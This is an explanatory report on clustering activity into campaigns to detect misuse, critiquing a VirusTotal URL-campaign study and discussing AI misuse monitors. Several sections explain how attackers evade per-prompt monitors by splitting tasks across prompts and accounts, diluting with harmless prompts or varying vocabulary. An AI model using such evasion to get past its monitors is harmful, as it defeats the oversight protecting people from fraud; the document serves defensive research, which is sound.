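# Grouping attacker activity into campaigns to detect AI misuse split across many prompts and accounts

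## URLs, prompts, accounts and campaigns

Companies that sell access to AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude try to catch customers who use them for fraud, hacking and other harm. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) says that most of these services judge each request on its own. An attacker can exploit this by spreading a task over many harmless-looking requests and many accounts. One defense is to group activity that seems related and judge it as a whole. Security researchers tried this earlier with malicious web addresses, because attackers vary every address they send out, and much of the vocabulary for grouping comes from that work.

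### Web addresses and the feeds that track them

A URL (uniform resource locator), or web address, gives the location of a page or file and the method for fetching it. *Characterizing Malicious URL Campaigns* (Almashor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) divides a URL into five parts. For Apple's English-language support page, these are the scheme ("https"), the sub-domain ("support"), the domain ("apple"), the suffix ("com") and the path ("/en-us/"). The paper's deceptive version of this address has the sub-domain "mail", the domain "get-apple" and the suffix "support". A hurried reader sees "apple" and "support" and thinks of Apple, but the address belongs to whoever bought the domain "get-apple". That owner can put any sub-domain before the domain and any path after it, and so can create many different URLs after buying a single domain.

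A malicious URL is one that someone uses to do harm, typically by phishing (luring people into typing passwords or card numbers into a fake page) or by delivering malware (harmful software). *EPhishCADE* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the intent behind a URL makes it malicious, not the characters in it. Classifying a URL from its characters alone therefore means guessing at the intent.

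A URL feed is a stream of records about URLs that security companies and researchers download. Feeds differ in which URLs they include. abuse.ch's *URLhaus Database* tracks 3,819,029 malicious URLs and gives each one's date added, status, tags and reporter. Reporters may submit only URLs that are delivering malware at the time, and the database doesn't accept phishing pages. VirusTotal sends any URL a user submits to about 70 security vendors and collects their verdicts. Its */url/feed* carries a report on every URL it scans, including harmless ones, so being in the feed doesn't show that a URL is malicious.

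Each VirusTotal record includes the URL, the number of vendors that flagged it, the date of its first submission and the country the submission came from. It also includes a content hash, a short fingerprint that VirusTotal computes from the page or file at that URL. Two URLs with identical content have the same hash, but changing even one character of the content produces a completely different hash.

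### Blocklists and classifiers

A blocklist is a list of URLs already found to be malicious. A browser or mail filter checks each new URL against the list and blocks it if it matches. *From Past to Present* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of detection methods, reports that blocklists raise few false alarms but miss newly made URLs. Both traits come from exact matching. For instance, the network-detection rules in abuse.ch's *URLhaus API* fire only when the exact listed URL appears in the traffic.

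Delays in updating the list make the gap worse. 9to5Google reported in 2024 that the average malicious site existed for less than 10 minutes, while Google's Chrome browser refreshed its on-device list of such sites only every 30 to 60 minutes. Google switched that year to checking its central list in real time and expected this to block 25% more phishing attempts, but the list still only covers URLs that somebody has already found.

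Blocklist maintainers can list whole domains, so that one entry covers every URL under a domain. This simple form of grouping carries the usual risk of flagging harmless items along with harmful ones, since a popular site may host one bad file among millions of good ones. To limit false alarms, abuse.ch leaves the million most popular domains (by the Tranco ranking) out of its domain lists.

A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, can assess a URL that has not been seen before. It first converts the URL into a row of numbers called features, such as the address's length, the number of sub-domains, the presence of certain words, the age of the domain's registration and the server's reputation. It then combines these features into a score. In the simplest version that Tian and colleagues describe, each feature *x* has a weight *w* learned in training, and the sign of the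 sum *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … determines whether the URL is classed as "malicious" or "benign". A classifier can therefore catch a malicious URL as soon as it appears if it resembles past ones, but it can also flag a harmless URL that resembles them. Whoever runs the classifier chooses the score that triggers an alarm, and lowering that threshold catches more malicious URLs but also produces more false alarms.

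### Prompts, accounts and metadata

A prompt is what a user sends to an AI model, such as a question, an instruction or a file to work on. People can word the same request in many ways, so a list of forbidden prompts would catch little misuse. AI services instead use classifiers or a second AI model that reads the exchange. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) call any such system a monitor in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. A monitor may check a single message or the whole conversation.

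Prompts usually arrive through an account and come with metadata, which is information about a request other than its content. According to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the company collects a customer's name, contact details, payment information and transaction history. With each visit, it also receives the date and time, the IP address (the network address the request comes from), the time zone and country, the type and version of the browser or other client software, the operating system, and device identifiers. The policy does not cover content that OpenAI processes for business customers, such as those who connect their own software to its models, because separate agreements govern it. The people typing those prompts may be the business's own customers, and one account may represent thousands of them.

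An account is a poor stand-in for a person, because one person can open several and an office or a family can share one. Metadata can help link accounts, but some kinds are stronger evidence than others. Two accounts that pay with the same card are probably related. A shared browser version is much weaker evidence, since millions of people use the same one, and an IP address can belong to a household or an entire university. Sun and colleagues regard such signals as useful but imperfect, and warn that a group built on them "may split one actor or merge unrelated users."

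Some services now ask for stronger proof of identity. Under a policy in force since July 8, 2026, Anthropic can require certain users of its Claude models to submit a selfie and a scan of a government ID, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. This check links an account to a face, but it covers only the users Anthropic asks and doesn't show whom they work with.

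### Items, clusters and campaigns

An item is a single thing that a detector judges, such as one URL or one prompt. A cluster is a set of items that an algorithm has grouped because they share some feature, such as a content hash or an IP address. A campaign is a set of items that one actor, or several acting together, uses for a common purpose. Defenders see clusters, which may not match the actual campaigns.

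The security literature uses these words more loosely. MITRE ATT&CK's *Campaigns*, part of a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, applies the term to any grouping of intrusion activity in a given period with common targets and objectives. The catalogue includes campaigns whose perpetrators nobody has identified, and it allows that several unaffiliated groups may take part in one operation. Kang and colleagues describe a typical campaign as having a common source *or* a common victim. Under the common-victim criterion, two unconnected gangs that both imitate PayPal could be grouped into one campaign.

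Their clustering method collects several signals for each phishing URL (the words in the address, the IP addresses behind it, the brand it imitates, the text of the page) and groups URLs that match on most of them. In their example, two URLs contain the words "paypal" and "login", resolve to the same IP address and lead to nearly identical pages, so they probably belong to the same campaign. A third imitates Amazon from another IP address and may belong to a different campaign, although one gang could be imitating both companies.

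Clusters do not always match campaigns. Suppose an AI service clusters prompts by IP address. One gang uses four accounts to write fake invoices, and an unrelated gang uses two accounts to write love letters for romance scams. Both romance accounts and two of the invoice accounts connect through the same VPN, a relay service that gives many customers a single IP address. The other two invoice accounts connect from a rented office. The VPN cluster then contains all of the romance campaign and half of the invoice campaign, while the office cluster contains the other half of the invoice campaign. The VPN cluster also includes a translator who happens to use the same VPN and belongs to no campaign.

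Changing the rule replaces some errors with others. If the service requires both the IP address and the subject to match, it separates the two gangs and probably excludes the translator, but it still splits the invoice campaign in two. If it requires only the subject to match, it unites the invoice campaign but also includes every honest bookkeeper who asked for help with an invoice that week.

The same confusion occurs with real data. Almashor and colleagues clustered URL submissions by content hash and suspected that the largest cluster, with 8,584,120 submissions, was a standard "page not found" error page. Later in the paper, they report that the largest phishing campaign they found also had exactly 8,584,120 submissions.

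### Measuring a detector

Four measures that recur in the evidence can be defined with a table of invented counts. In this example, a detector reads 61,000 prompts one at a time. Five campaigns sent 1,000 of them in total, and ordinary users sent the rest.

| Who sent the prompts | Prompts sent | Prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign A | 500 | 20 |
| Campaign B | 300 | 12 |
| Campaign C | 140 | 7 |
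| Campaign D | 50 | 1 |
| Campaign E | 10 | 0 |
| Ordinary users | 60,000 | 60 |

- **Item recall** is the share of all harmful items that the detector flags: 40 of 1,000, or 4%.
- **Campaign recall** is the share of campaigns in which the detector flags at least one harmful item: four of five, or 80%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really are harmful: 40 of 100, or 40%.
- **False positive rate** is the share of harmless items that the detector flags: 60 of 60,000, or 0.1%.

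So on the same day, the same detector misses 96% of the harmful prompts but catches at least one prompt from 80% of the campaigns. Reporting only one of these figures would give readers a badly skewed idea of the detector. Item recall can also be higher than campaign recall. A detector that recognised every prompt of campaign A and nothing else would have an item recall of 50% and a campaign recall of 20%.

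Campaign recall also overstates detection performance in another way. Twenty flags in campaign A count as a success, even though the other 480 prompts got through, and similar prompts will keep getting through unless the service can connect them to the twenty it flagged. In real traffic, nobody has the true list of campaigns. Researchers count clusters instead, so campaign recall is only as good as the clustering.

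Precision depends heavily on how rare the harm is. With ten times as many ordinary prompts and the same false positive rate, the detector in the table would raise 600 false alarms instead of 60, and its precision would fall from 40% to about 6%. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1, a popular summary score, because misuse is much rarer in the world than in a benchmark built to study it. They instead report recall at a fixed false positive rate of at most 10% of harmless conversations.

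A 10% false-positive limit is lenient. For the prompts in the table, it would permit 6,000 false alarms, six times the number of harmful prompts. Sun and colleagues set much tighter limits for a usable defence, which may block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same kind of help that an attacker needs and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. A rate that looks tiny per prompt may also be large per user. At 0.1% per prompt, a harmless user who sends a thousand prompts can expect about one false flag.

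### Split requests

The table also assumes that each harmful prompt is harmful by itself. In a split request, somebody divides a harmful task into several prompts that each look acceptable alone, and the harm appears only when somebody combines the answers. Researchers call this technique a decomposition attack.

The comparison with URLs is weaker for split requests. Every working URL in a phishing campaign leads to a page that can steal from someone, but one piece of a split request may match a student's or engineer's question word for word. Whether such a piece counts as harmful depends on who receives the answer and what other answers that person has.

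Three questions need evidence. The first is whether judging items one at a time misses attacks that vary from item to item, and how many it misses. The second is whether grouping catches those attacks at a false positive rate that a service could tolerate. The third is whether a group shows that one adversary is behind it. An investigator who opened the VPN cluster would find both gangs, but reporting them as a single criminal operation with four accounts would be wrong about the number of gangs and the size of one of them.

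## Why judging items one at a time loses recall

The detector in the invented table missed 96% of the harmful prompts. A detector that judges items one at a time can miss a harmful item because it is new and not on any list, because it shows too little sign of harm to trigger an alarm, or because it shows no sign of harm at all. Better lists help with new items and better classifiers help with weak signs of harm, but neither helps when an item shows no sign of harm.

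### New items, weak signals and no signal

A blocklist contains only what somebody has already found. Almashor and colleagues traced two URLs, on the domains "everyday-vouchers" and "sweepstakehunter", that led to identical content. Users submitted the first to VirusTotal six times before Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist most web browsers use, flagged it on January 2, 2020. The second appeared shortly afterwards and was still unflagged after five submissions, when the data ended. When the researchers checked again more than a year later, both URLs were on Google's list.

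Older security tools had the same weakness. Intrusion detection systems read a network's logs and raise an alarm when they find signs of a break-in, often by matching signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) reviews a large test of these systems done for DARPA, the US defense research agency, in which detection rates fell sharply on previously unknown attacks. A more general signature covers more variants of an attack, but it also matches more harmless activity.

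Whether a detector flags a weak signal depends on its alarm threshold. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on 1,000 harmful requests about known attack techniques and 750 harmless security questions. At a strict threshold, the language model Kimi K3, used as a classifier, flagged 576 of the harmful requests and one harmless question. At a looser threshold, it flagged 755 harmful requests and 22 harmless questions. The additional 179 harmful requests had scored higher than most harmless questions, but too low to cross the strict threshold.

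Splitting a harmful task leaves less sign of misuse in each piece. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, compared the internal activity that different prompts produce in a language model. Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, resembled questions that safety-trained models refuse. The pieces of split requests mostly resembled questions that models answer, and the more pieces a task was divided into, the more harmless they looked.

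In the extreme case, one piece of an attack matches an honest user's request word for word, so no classifier judging that prompt alone can block the attacker without also blocking the honest user. Sun and colleagues built their experiments around such matched benign requests, and the scores they tested barely separated the attackers' requests from the benign ones after the researchers removed an accidental difference in format.

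Real cases can include requests that look harmless on their own. Brown and colleagues recount that the perpetrator of a vehicle bombing in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a classifier that reads each prompt separately, and its error analysis reports that some missed prompts are harmful only in a wider conversation that the classifier doesn't receive.

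### One hit for a whole cluster

Suppose a detector catches each harmful item with probability *p*, independently of the others. It misses all *n* items in a campaign with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so its chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 5% and *n* = 100, that chance is 99.4%.

If the service puts exactly those 100 items in one cluster and flags all of them after a single hit, item recall rises from 5% to about 99% with no improvement in the detector. Almashor and colleagues apply this rule to URLs, counting every URL in a cluster with identical content as malicious if Google's list contains one of them.

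The gain depends on the size of the campaign. At a 5% chance of a hit per item, a campaign of ten items has a 40% chance of producing at least one hit, and it takes 59 items to reach 95%. The gain also depends on when the service acts. On average, about 19 items get through before the first hit, and the service can't take back answers it has already sent. If it starts blocking at the first hit, it stops about 81 of the 100 items.

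The same rule is also more likely to wrongly flag a harmless cluster the larger the cluster is. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per item, a harmless cluster of 100 items has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag, and one of 1,000 items has a 63% chance. Reducing the chance for 1,000 items to 1% would require a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 per item.

Alfano and colleagues faced this problem in long working sessions with an AI model. Their detector, Iris Cyber Probe, is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity at each token (a word or part of a word), so it has many chances to raise a false alarm, and a single false alarm can interrupt a whole session. They therefore chose thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, rather than 5% of the pieces within them. In a separate set of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, some of them very long,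 those thresholds flagged 0.56%.

When a cluster groups unrelated items, one detection can wrongly flag the rest. If the URLs in Almashor and colleagues' largest cluster really were just returning the same error page, one malicious URL that had gone offline and begun returning that page would have caused all the others to be marked as malicious.

A service can require more than one flagged item before it flags a cluster. Requiring three still catches 88% of the 100-item campaigns above and cuts the share of harmless 1,000-item clusters flagged from 63% to 8%.

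### Adding up weak scores

Counting flags discards information because an item just below the threshold counts the same as one with no sign of harm. The alternative is to add up the scores.

Suppose harmful items score an average of 0.2 standard deviations higher than harmless ones, where the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. This difference is too small to classify a single item reliably, because the two groups overlap almost completely. But when a detector adds the scores of *n* independent items, the difference grows in proportion to *n*, while the random spread grows only in proportion to √*n*. For 100 harmful items, the total difference is 100 × 0.2 = 20 and the spread is √100 = 10, so the cluster's total score is 2 standard deviations above that of a typical harmless cluster of the same size.

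Harmless items dilute this signal. If the cluster also contains 900 of them, the difference is still 20, but the spread rises to √1,000, or about 32, so the difference is only 0.63 times the spread. The table shows how many harmful clusters a detector would catch if it were allowed to wrongly flag 1% of harmless clusters, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| What the detector scores | Standard deviations above harmless | Share caught |
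|---|---|---|
| One harmful item | 0.2 | 1.7% |
| 100 harmful items | 2 | 37% |
| 100 harmful and 900 harmless items | 0.63 | 4.5% |
| 400 harmful items | 4 | 95% |
| Any number of items with no signal | 0 | 1% |

An attacker can cause this dilution deliberately by also sending harmless prompts. Brown and colleagues' 2025 defense keeps only each user's most suspicious prompts, up to 30. How much this helps depends on how much higher harmful prompts score than harmless ones. Picking 30 prompts at random from the diluted cluster would yield three harmful ones on average. Picking the 30 highest-scoring prompts would yield about four if harmful prompts score 0.2 standard deviations higher, but about 26 if they score 2 standard deviations higher.

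*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that takes a similar approach across accounts. It groups related conversations and adds up the highest suspicion scores in each group. If the sum is large enough, it passes the most suspicious conversations to a language model that reads them together. Several moderate scores can therefore trigger a review that none of them would trigger alone.

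Reading conversations together can also reveal misuse that adding up their scores cannot. If harmful and harmless items have the same average score, a sum over even a million of them is no better than chance. But two prompts that are unremarkable separately may form a recognisable plan when read together. A monitor can detect that plan only if the right prompts are already grouped, which depends entirely on the clustering when the individual scores carry no signal.

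### When items are not independent

This arithmetic assumes that the detector's result on each item is independent of its results on the others. But an attacker may make 100 items from one template. If the detector misses the template, it may miss every copy, so the chance of catching at least one item stays near 5% instead of rising to 99.4%. The assumption that *p* is the same in campaigns of any size is also doubtful, because Almashor and colleagues found that Google's list caught a smaller share of the URLs in large campaigns than in small ones.

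Sums of scores have a similar problem. If the scores within a cluster have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* items count as only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 100 harmful items count as about nine, and their cluster stands out by 0.6 standard deviations instead of 2. Even an unlimited number of items would raise this to only 0.63.

Harmless users cause correlated errors as well. A computer security teacher may send hundreds of prompts that all score high for the same innocent reason, and adding up the scores makes that person look like a determined attacker. Requiring several flags doesn't help much either. Suppose the false flags in the 1,000-item harmless clusters come in bunches of ten. Then about 10% of the clusters receive false flags instead of 63%, but each of those receives at least ten, so a three-flag rule still flags them all.

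The 2026 monitor removes exact duplicates from a cluster before adding up the scores. Near-copies can still add to the total, and so can a run of different prompts from the same security teacher. Brown and colleagues' testers also found that in earlier versions, ambiguous examples could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause many false alarms.

Similar prompts are easier to group. When testers retried variants of a jailbreak under different user names, the monitor could group the variants because they resembled one another. However, a hundred near-copies provide little independent evidence. A hundred unrelated prompts would provide more but are much harder to group.

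### Rare attacks and frequent false alarms

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. People tend to overlook this when they judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy alone, which is called the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson imagines an office with a few dozen users that records 1,000,000 log entries a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each affects ten entries. If a detection system examines entries in blocks of ten, it makes 100,000 decisions a day, and only two of those blocks contain an intrusion.

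Suppose the system catches both intrusions. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it also raises about one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of its alarms are real. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real. Missing some attacks lowers this share much less. At the lower false positive rate, catching only 70% of intrusions reduces it from 66% to 58%.

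Axelsson assumed the numbers of entries and intrusions rather than measuring them, but the conclusion holds whenever harmless activity vastly outnumbers attacks. Axelsson also infers, from studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, that most people have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is costly but ignoring alarms makes the system useless.

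Axelsson also raises the unit of analysis problem, which is how much data a system should examine before it decides. Grouping changes that unit from an item to a cluster, but harmful clusters are rare too. A hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 prompts and sorts them perfectly into 10,000 clusters of 100, of which ten are campaigns and the rest are harmless. The detector again catches 5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. When it judges prompts one at a time, it flags 50 harmful prompts and 999 harmless ones, a precision of 4.8%.

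| Rule for flagging a cluster | Campaigns flagged, of 10 | Harmless clusters flagged, of 9,990 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one flagged prompt | 9.9 | 951 | 1% |
| At least three flagged prompts | 8.8 | 1.5 | 85% |
| At least three, with false flags in bunches of ten | 8.8 | 99 | 8% |

The one-flag rule catches nearly every campaign, but it misclassifies about 95,000 harmless prompts and has lower precision than judging prompts one at a time. The three-flag rule performs very well only when false flags are independent. A service can't tell which of the last two rows describes its traffic without measuring how false flags cluster among its real users.

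### Varied URLs and split requests

The example also assumes perfect clusters, which are much easier to approximate with URLs than with split requests. The page at "sweepstakehunter" had the same content hash as the one at "everyday-vouchers". As Almashor and colleagues point out, a detector that compared hashes would have flagged the second URL on its first appearance, even though nothing in the address connected it with the first. New URLs cost an attacker very little, so many of them can lead to the same page, and the defender can group them by that page's content.

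Attackers can defeat the hash by changing the page slightly for every visitor. Almashor and colleagues suggest that defenders could then compare IP addresses, server characteristics or the pages' underlying code. A page that imitates Apple's must still look enough like the original to fool someone, so some similarity will probably remain however often the attacker changes the details.

The pieces of a split request need not resemble one another. Brown and colleagues' 2025 paper describes people who used AI models to get remote jobs under false identities, asking for help with cover letters and answers to interview questions, among other things. These two requests have different content, so comparing hashes would never connect them. They share a purpose, but it may not appear in either prompt.

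The pieces of an attack sometimes share subtle features, which Brown and colleagues argue they inherit from its goal. The 2026 monitor relies on these features when it converts each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups conversations whose embeddings are close. But the team's testers found that changes in vocabulary could scatter one attack across several neighbouring clusters and delay its detection.

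Grouping by subject would also group the impostors with thousands of honest job applicants. A matching hash is mostly enough to show that URLs belong together, since every address in the cluster led to the same content. But identical prompts don't show whether their answers went to one person or to many, and Sun and colleagues prove that it isn't always possible to tell from the requests alone.

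## A study of 311 million URL submissions

In a 2021 paper, Almashor and colleagues used content hashes to group URLs from two months of VirusTotal's feed, December 2019 to January 2020, into campaigns. They reported that Google Safe Browsing had listed about three-quarters of the URLs in small campaigns but very few of those in the largest. This is weaker evidence than it seems that attackers can defeat a blocklist by varying their URLs, because the researchers counted a campaign only if Google had listed part of it, and they checked the list more than a year late. They also seem to have counted an error page as their largest campaign.

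*Unraveling Threat Intelligence Through the Lens of Malicious URL Campaigns* (Almashor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) presents the study for corporate security teams, with the same main counts and detection rates. The paper appeared under the same title at the AINTEC conference (Almashor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023).

### From submissions to campaigns

VirusTotal gave the researchers 311,588,127 submissions of 77,037,939 different URLs. Many URLs appear repeatedly because several users submitted them or one user's software kept resubmitting them. Software sent more than 91% of the submissions, and ten organisations accounted for almost half, so the number of submissions is a poor measure of how many people an attack reached.

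The researchers grouped the submissions by content hash, leaving out the 11% that had none, and set aside clusters with only one submission. They kept the remaining clusters in which at least one of VirusTotal's roughly 72 security vendors had flagged at least one submission. In April 2021, they looked up those clusters' URLs on Google's list and kept each cluster with at least one listed URL. They chose Google's list because it was by far the largest. In *How Many Phish Can Tweet?*, Bell (2020) counted more than 17 times as many entries in it as in two other well-known phishing lists combined.

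| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Submissions | 311,588,127 |
| Submissions with a content hash | 276,098,482 |
| Different URLs | 77,037,939 |
| Clusters with the same content hash | 82,933,337 |
| Clusters with at least two submissions | 7,560,630 |
| Those with at least one vendor flag | 2,617,572 |
| Those with at least one URL on Google's list | 77,810 |
| Those with several different URLs | 18,360 |

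There are more clusters than URLs because a page can change between submissions, which gives the same URL a new hash and puts it in a second cluster.

Almashor and colleagues call the 77,810 clusters malicious campaigns. Most of them, 59,450, consist of a single URL that users submitted repeatedly. The other 18,360 contain 9,900,146 URLs, more than 99% of the total.

The voucher and sweepstake URLs that led to identical content form one of these clusters. Google flagged the voucher URL in one of the cluster's 12 submissions, and the other 11 received no flags. The cluster is therefore among the least suspicious 5% of flagged clusters. A rule based on the average number of flags would probably have ignored it, but a hash match would have caught the sweepstake URL at once.

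### What a vendor flag is worth

The 77,810 campaigns make up only 2.97% of the clusters that vendors had flagged. Nobody knows how many of the flagged clusters were malicious, so this percentage doesn't measure campaign recall, though the researchers present it as a sign of the blocklist's limits. Choo, Nabeel and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports on Phishing* that accepting a single vendor's flag brings in many false positives. If each of 72 vendors independently flagged 0.1% of harmless URLs, about 7% of harmless URLs would have at least one flag.

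Careful human checking doesn't always establish whether a URL is malicious either. Experts working with Choo and colleagues examined 3,800 URLs from VirusTotal and could agree on a label for only 773, of which they judged 421 harmless. Vendors also miss malicious URLs, especially new ones, and their performance peaked around the fifth day after a URL first appeared. Some of the 4.9 million clusters that Almashor and colleagues set aside for having no flags may therefore have been malicious.

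Vendor flags are still somewhat informative. The 2021 paper ranks the flagged clusters by their average number of flags per submission. Google had listed at least one URL in 8.9% of clusters in the top twentieth but in only 0.7% of those in the bottom twentieth, even though the bottom clusters each contained far more URLs and so had more chances to include a listed one.

The gap is still large under a stricter standard. The 77,810 campaigns averaged 6.2 flags per submission, and 605,323 other clusters averaged more than that but had no URL on Google's list. If all of those clusters were malicious, the list included URLs from at most 11% of the campaigns above that level. But Choo and colleagues found that some vendors' verdicts are highly correlated, so six flags may amount to fewer than six independent judgments.

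### Pages that change

A content hash groups URLs only if their content is identical. According to the 2021 paper, vendors flagged 17,116,732 different pieces of content, but only 2,617,572 appeared in more than one submission. The researchers therefore set aside 85% of the flagged content before consulting Google's list.

Some of that content may really have appeared only once, and some may have come from attackers who alter the page for each visitor. A page can also change for harmless reasons, such as displaying the time. The study can't separate these cases, so it doesn't estimate how many campaigns varied both their URLs and their content.

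Phishing pages do change. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, monitored 286,237 phishing URLs, visiting each site every 30 minutes until it went offline. Sites whose appearance changed more than 100 times lasted a median of 17 days, compared with 1.93 hours for those that changed little. The researchers take this as evidence that changing a page keeps it online. But at that rate of visits, a site had to survive for at least two days for 100 changes to be recorded, so the two groups' lifetimes were bound to differ greatly.

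### Detection by campaign size

In a 2021 paper, Almashor and colleagues calculated the share of URLs that were on Google's list for each of 15,505 phishing campaigns. The rate was 74.32% for campaigns of up to 100 URLs and 13.27% for the 1,040 larger ones. Among the larger campaigns, those with more than 10,000 URLs had a rate of 2.46%.

Some of this decline is a selection effect. The comparison included a campaign only if Google had listed at least one of its URLs, so the lowest possible share of listed URLs was 50% for a two-URL campaign and 0.1% for a 1,000-URL campaign. This rule excluded campaigns that Google had missed completely, and a small campaign is much easier to miss completely than a large one.

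Suppose Google lists each URL independently with probability *p*. A campaign of *n* URLs then has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of entering the comparison, and the expected share of listed URLs among the campaigns that do enter is

*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ).

With *p* = 5%, this comes to 51% for campaigns of two URLs and 5% for campaigns of 1,000, although the list is equally good at detecting both.

However, a uniform 5% chance doesn't fit the data well. The 2021 paper reports that Google had listed every URL in about half of the 18,360 campaigns with several URLs. If each URL had an independent 5% chance of being listed, Google would have listed every URL in fewer than 3% of the two-URL campaigns in the comparison and in almost none of the larger ones. The list seems to have covered some campaigns almost completely and others hardly at all.

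Uneven coverage can make the selection effect much stronger. Suppose Google lists 90% of the URLs in one of every eight campaigns and 0.1% of the URLs in the rest, regardless of campaign size. Coverage as low as 0.1% is realistic, since the 2021 paper describes large campaigns in which Google had listed one URL of 1,053, two of 1,589 and two of 4,081. A poorly covered campaign with two URLs has only a 0.2% chance of entering the comparison, but one with 10,000 URLs is almost certain to enter. The small campaigns that enter are therefore nearly all well covered.

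| URLs in the campaign | Apparent rate if Google lists 5% of all URLs | Apparent rate with uneven coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 90% |
| 10 | 12% | 85% |
| 100 | 5% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 11% |

In both columns, the list works equally well for campaigns of all sizes. But with uneven coverage, the apparent rate falls from small to large campaigns about as steeply as the reported rate did. These numbers are invented, and large campaigns may really be harder to detect. The example's rate also stays above the 2.46% reported for the very largest campaigns, so something else may have lowered that figure.

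The 2021 paper includes one figure that avoids this selection effect. The researchers checked all 333,728 URLs in the top 5% of flagged clusters by flags per submission, including clusters with no listed URL. These clusters averaged only about 2.5 URLs each, but Google had listed just 5.4% of their URLs. Even allowing for some harmless clusters, that is far below the 74.32% for small campaigns. By April 2021, the list apparently contained few of the URLs from small campaigns either. Neither version of the study makes a fair comparison, which would include unlisted clusters of every size.

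The researchers' evidence that attackers constantly change URLs has a similar weakness. They divided the number of different URLs in each campaign by the number of submissions and found an average of 61.58%. The figure was 100% in 5,498 campaigns, meaning no URL appeared twice. But a cluster with only two submissions scores 100% if the two URLs differ, and clusters of that size were very common. The average was 35.95% for campaigns of more than 100 URLs.

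### A list checked 14 months late

By April 2021, about 14 months had passed since the last submission, and Google could have removed many entries. Almashor and colleagues responded in the 2021 paper that Google was unlikely to remove them so soon and that 17,895 URLs from the most-flagged clusters were still on the list. But that count doesn't show how many others had been removed. They also suggested that large campaigns had low detection rates because malicious URLs are short-lived and drop off blocklists, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that Google was unlikely to remove entries so soon. The 2022 version keeps this suggestion but omits the response about removals.

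Other measurements suggest that removals matter. Bell tracked Google's list for 75 days in 2019. In that time, Google removed 633,321 of 1,731,452 entries at least once. The removed entries had been on the list for a median of 10 days. If Google kept removing entries at that pace and never restored any, fewer than one in ten would remain after 14 months. The real share is probably higher, because Bell found that Google restored many entries, some several times.

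Google has good reason to remove old entries, since few malicious sites last long. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes a check of 50 websites from older collections of scam and spam text messages, which found that nearly all of the sites had become harmless.

Removals also strengthen the selection effect. Suppose Google had listed every URL in every campaign in January 2020, and each entry had a 10% chance of still being listed in April 2021. Then 81% of the two-URL campaigns would have lost both entries and dropped out of the comparison, and the rest would have an apparent detection rate of 53%. Nearly all the 1,000-URL campaigns would remain, with an apparent rate of 10%, even though Google had originally listed all their URLs.

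Checking a blocklist late can also make it look better than it was. Google had listed the sweepstake URL by April 2021, but that did not protect anyone who visited it in January 2020. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) reports that blocklists detected domains registered for phishing a median of 16.3 days after registration. Many phishing sites disappear within hours of being reported, so a blocklist may add a URL only after its site has gone.

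VirusTotal's records seem to have included Google's verdict at the time of each submission, since the researchers could date the flag on the voucher URL. Comparing those verdicts across campaign sizes would have avoided the problem of later removals. The other vendors' verdicts do date from the time of submission, and they show a milder decline, from an average of six vendors detecting campaigns of up to 100 URLs to four detecting larger ones. Even this comparison covers only campaigns that passed the check against Google's list.

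Lee and colleagues provide newer and sounder evidence on how many phishing URLs Google's list misses. They took their URLs from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, which gathers reports from security companies, banks and internet providers, so the study could include URLs that weren't on Google's list. They collected Google's list during the same five months. Google listed 18.4% of the URLs, after an average of 4.5 days, and about 84% of the phishing sites went offline before Google detected them. The study doesn't compare campaigns of different sizes, so it can't show whether varying URLs lowers the share that Google lists.

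### The error page

The suspected error page and the largest phishing campaign each have 8,584,120 submissions. The researchers' chart shows only one cluster of that size, so both descriptions must refer to the same cluster, which has 1,391,080 URLs. Almashor and colleagues repeat both descriptions in the 2022 version, but call the cluster the "largest campaign" rather than the "largest phishing campaign".

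The cluster could still be a real campaign, since the error page was only a guess and neither version describes what the page contained. But a default error page would explain how the cluster passed every test. Many unrelated web servers send the same one, and some of them had probably hosted malicious pages that had since gone offline. With 1.39 million URLs, a match with Google's list was almost certain even if Google had listed only one in 100,000 of them.

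A false merge of this size would distort several results. The cluster accounts for 14% of the URLs in the 77,810 campaigns and 22% of their submissions. Without it, the average size of the 1,040 phishing campaigns with more than 100 URLs would fall from 5,132 URLs to about 3,800.

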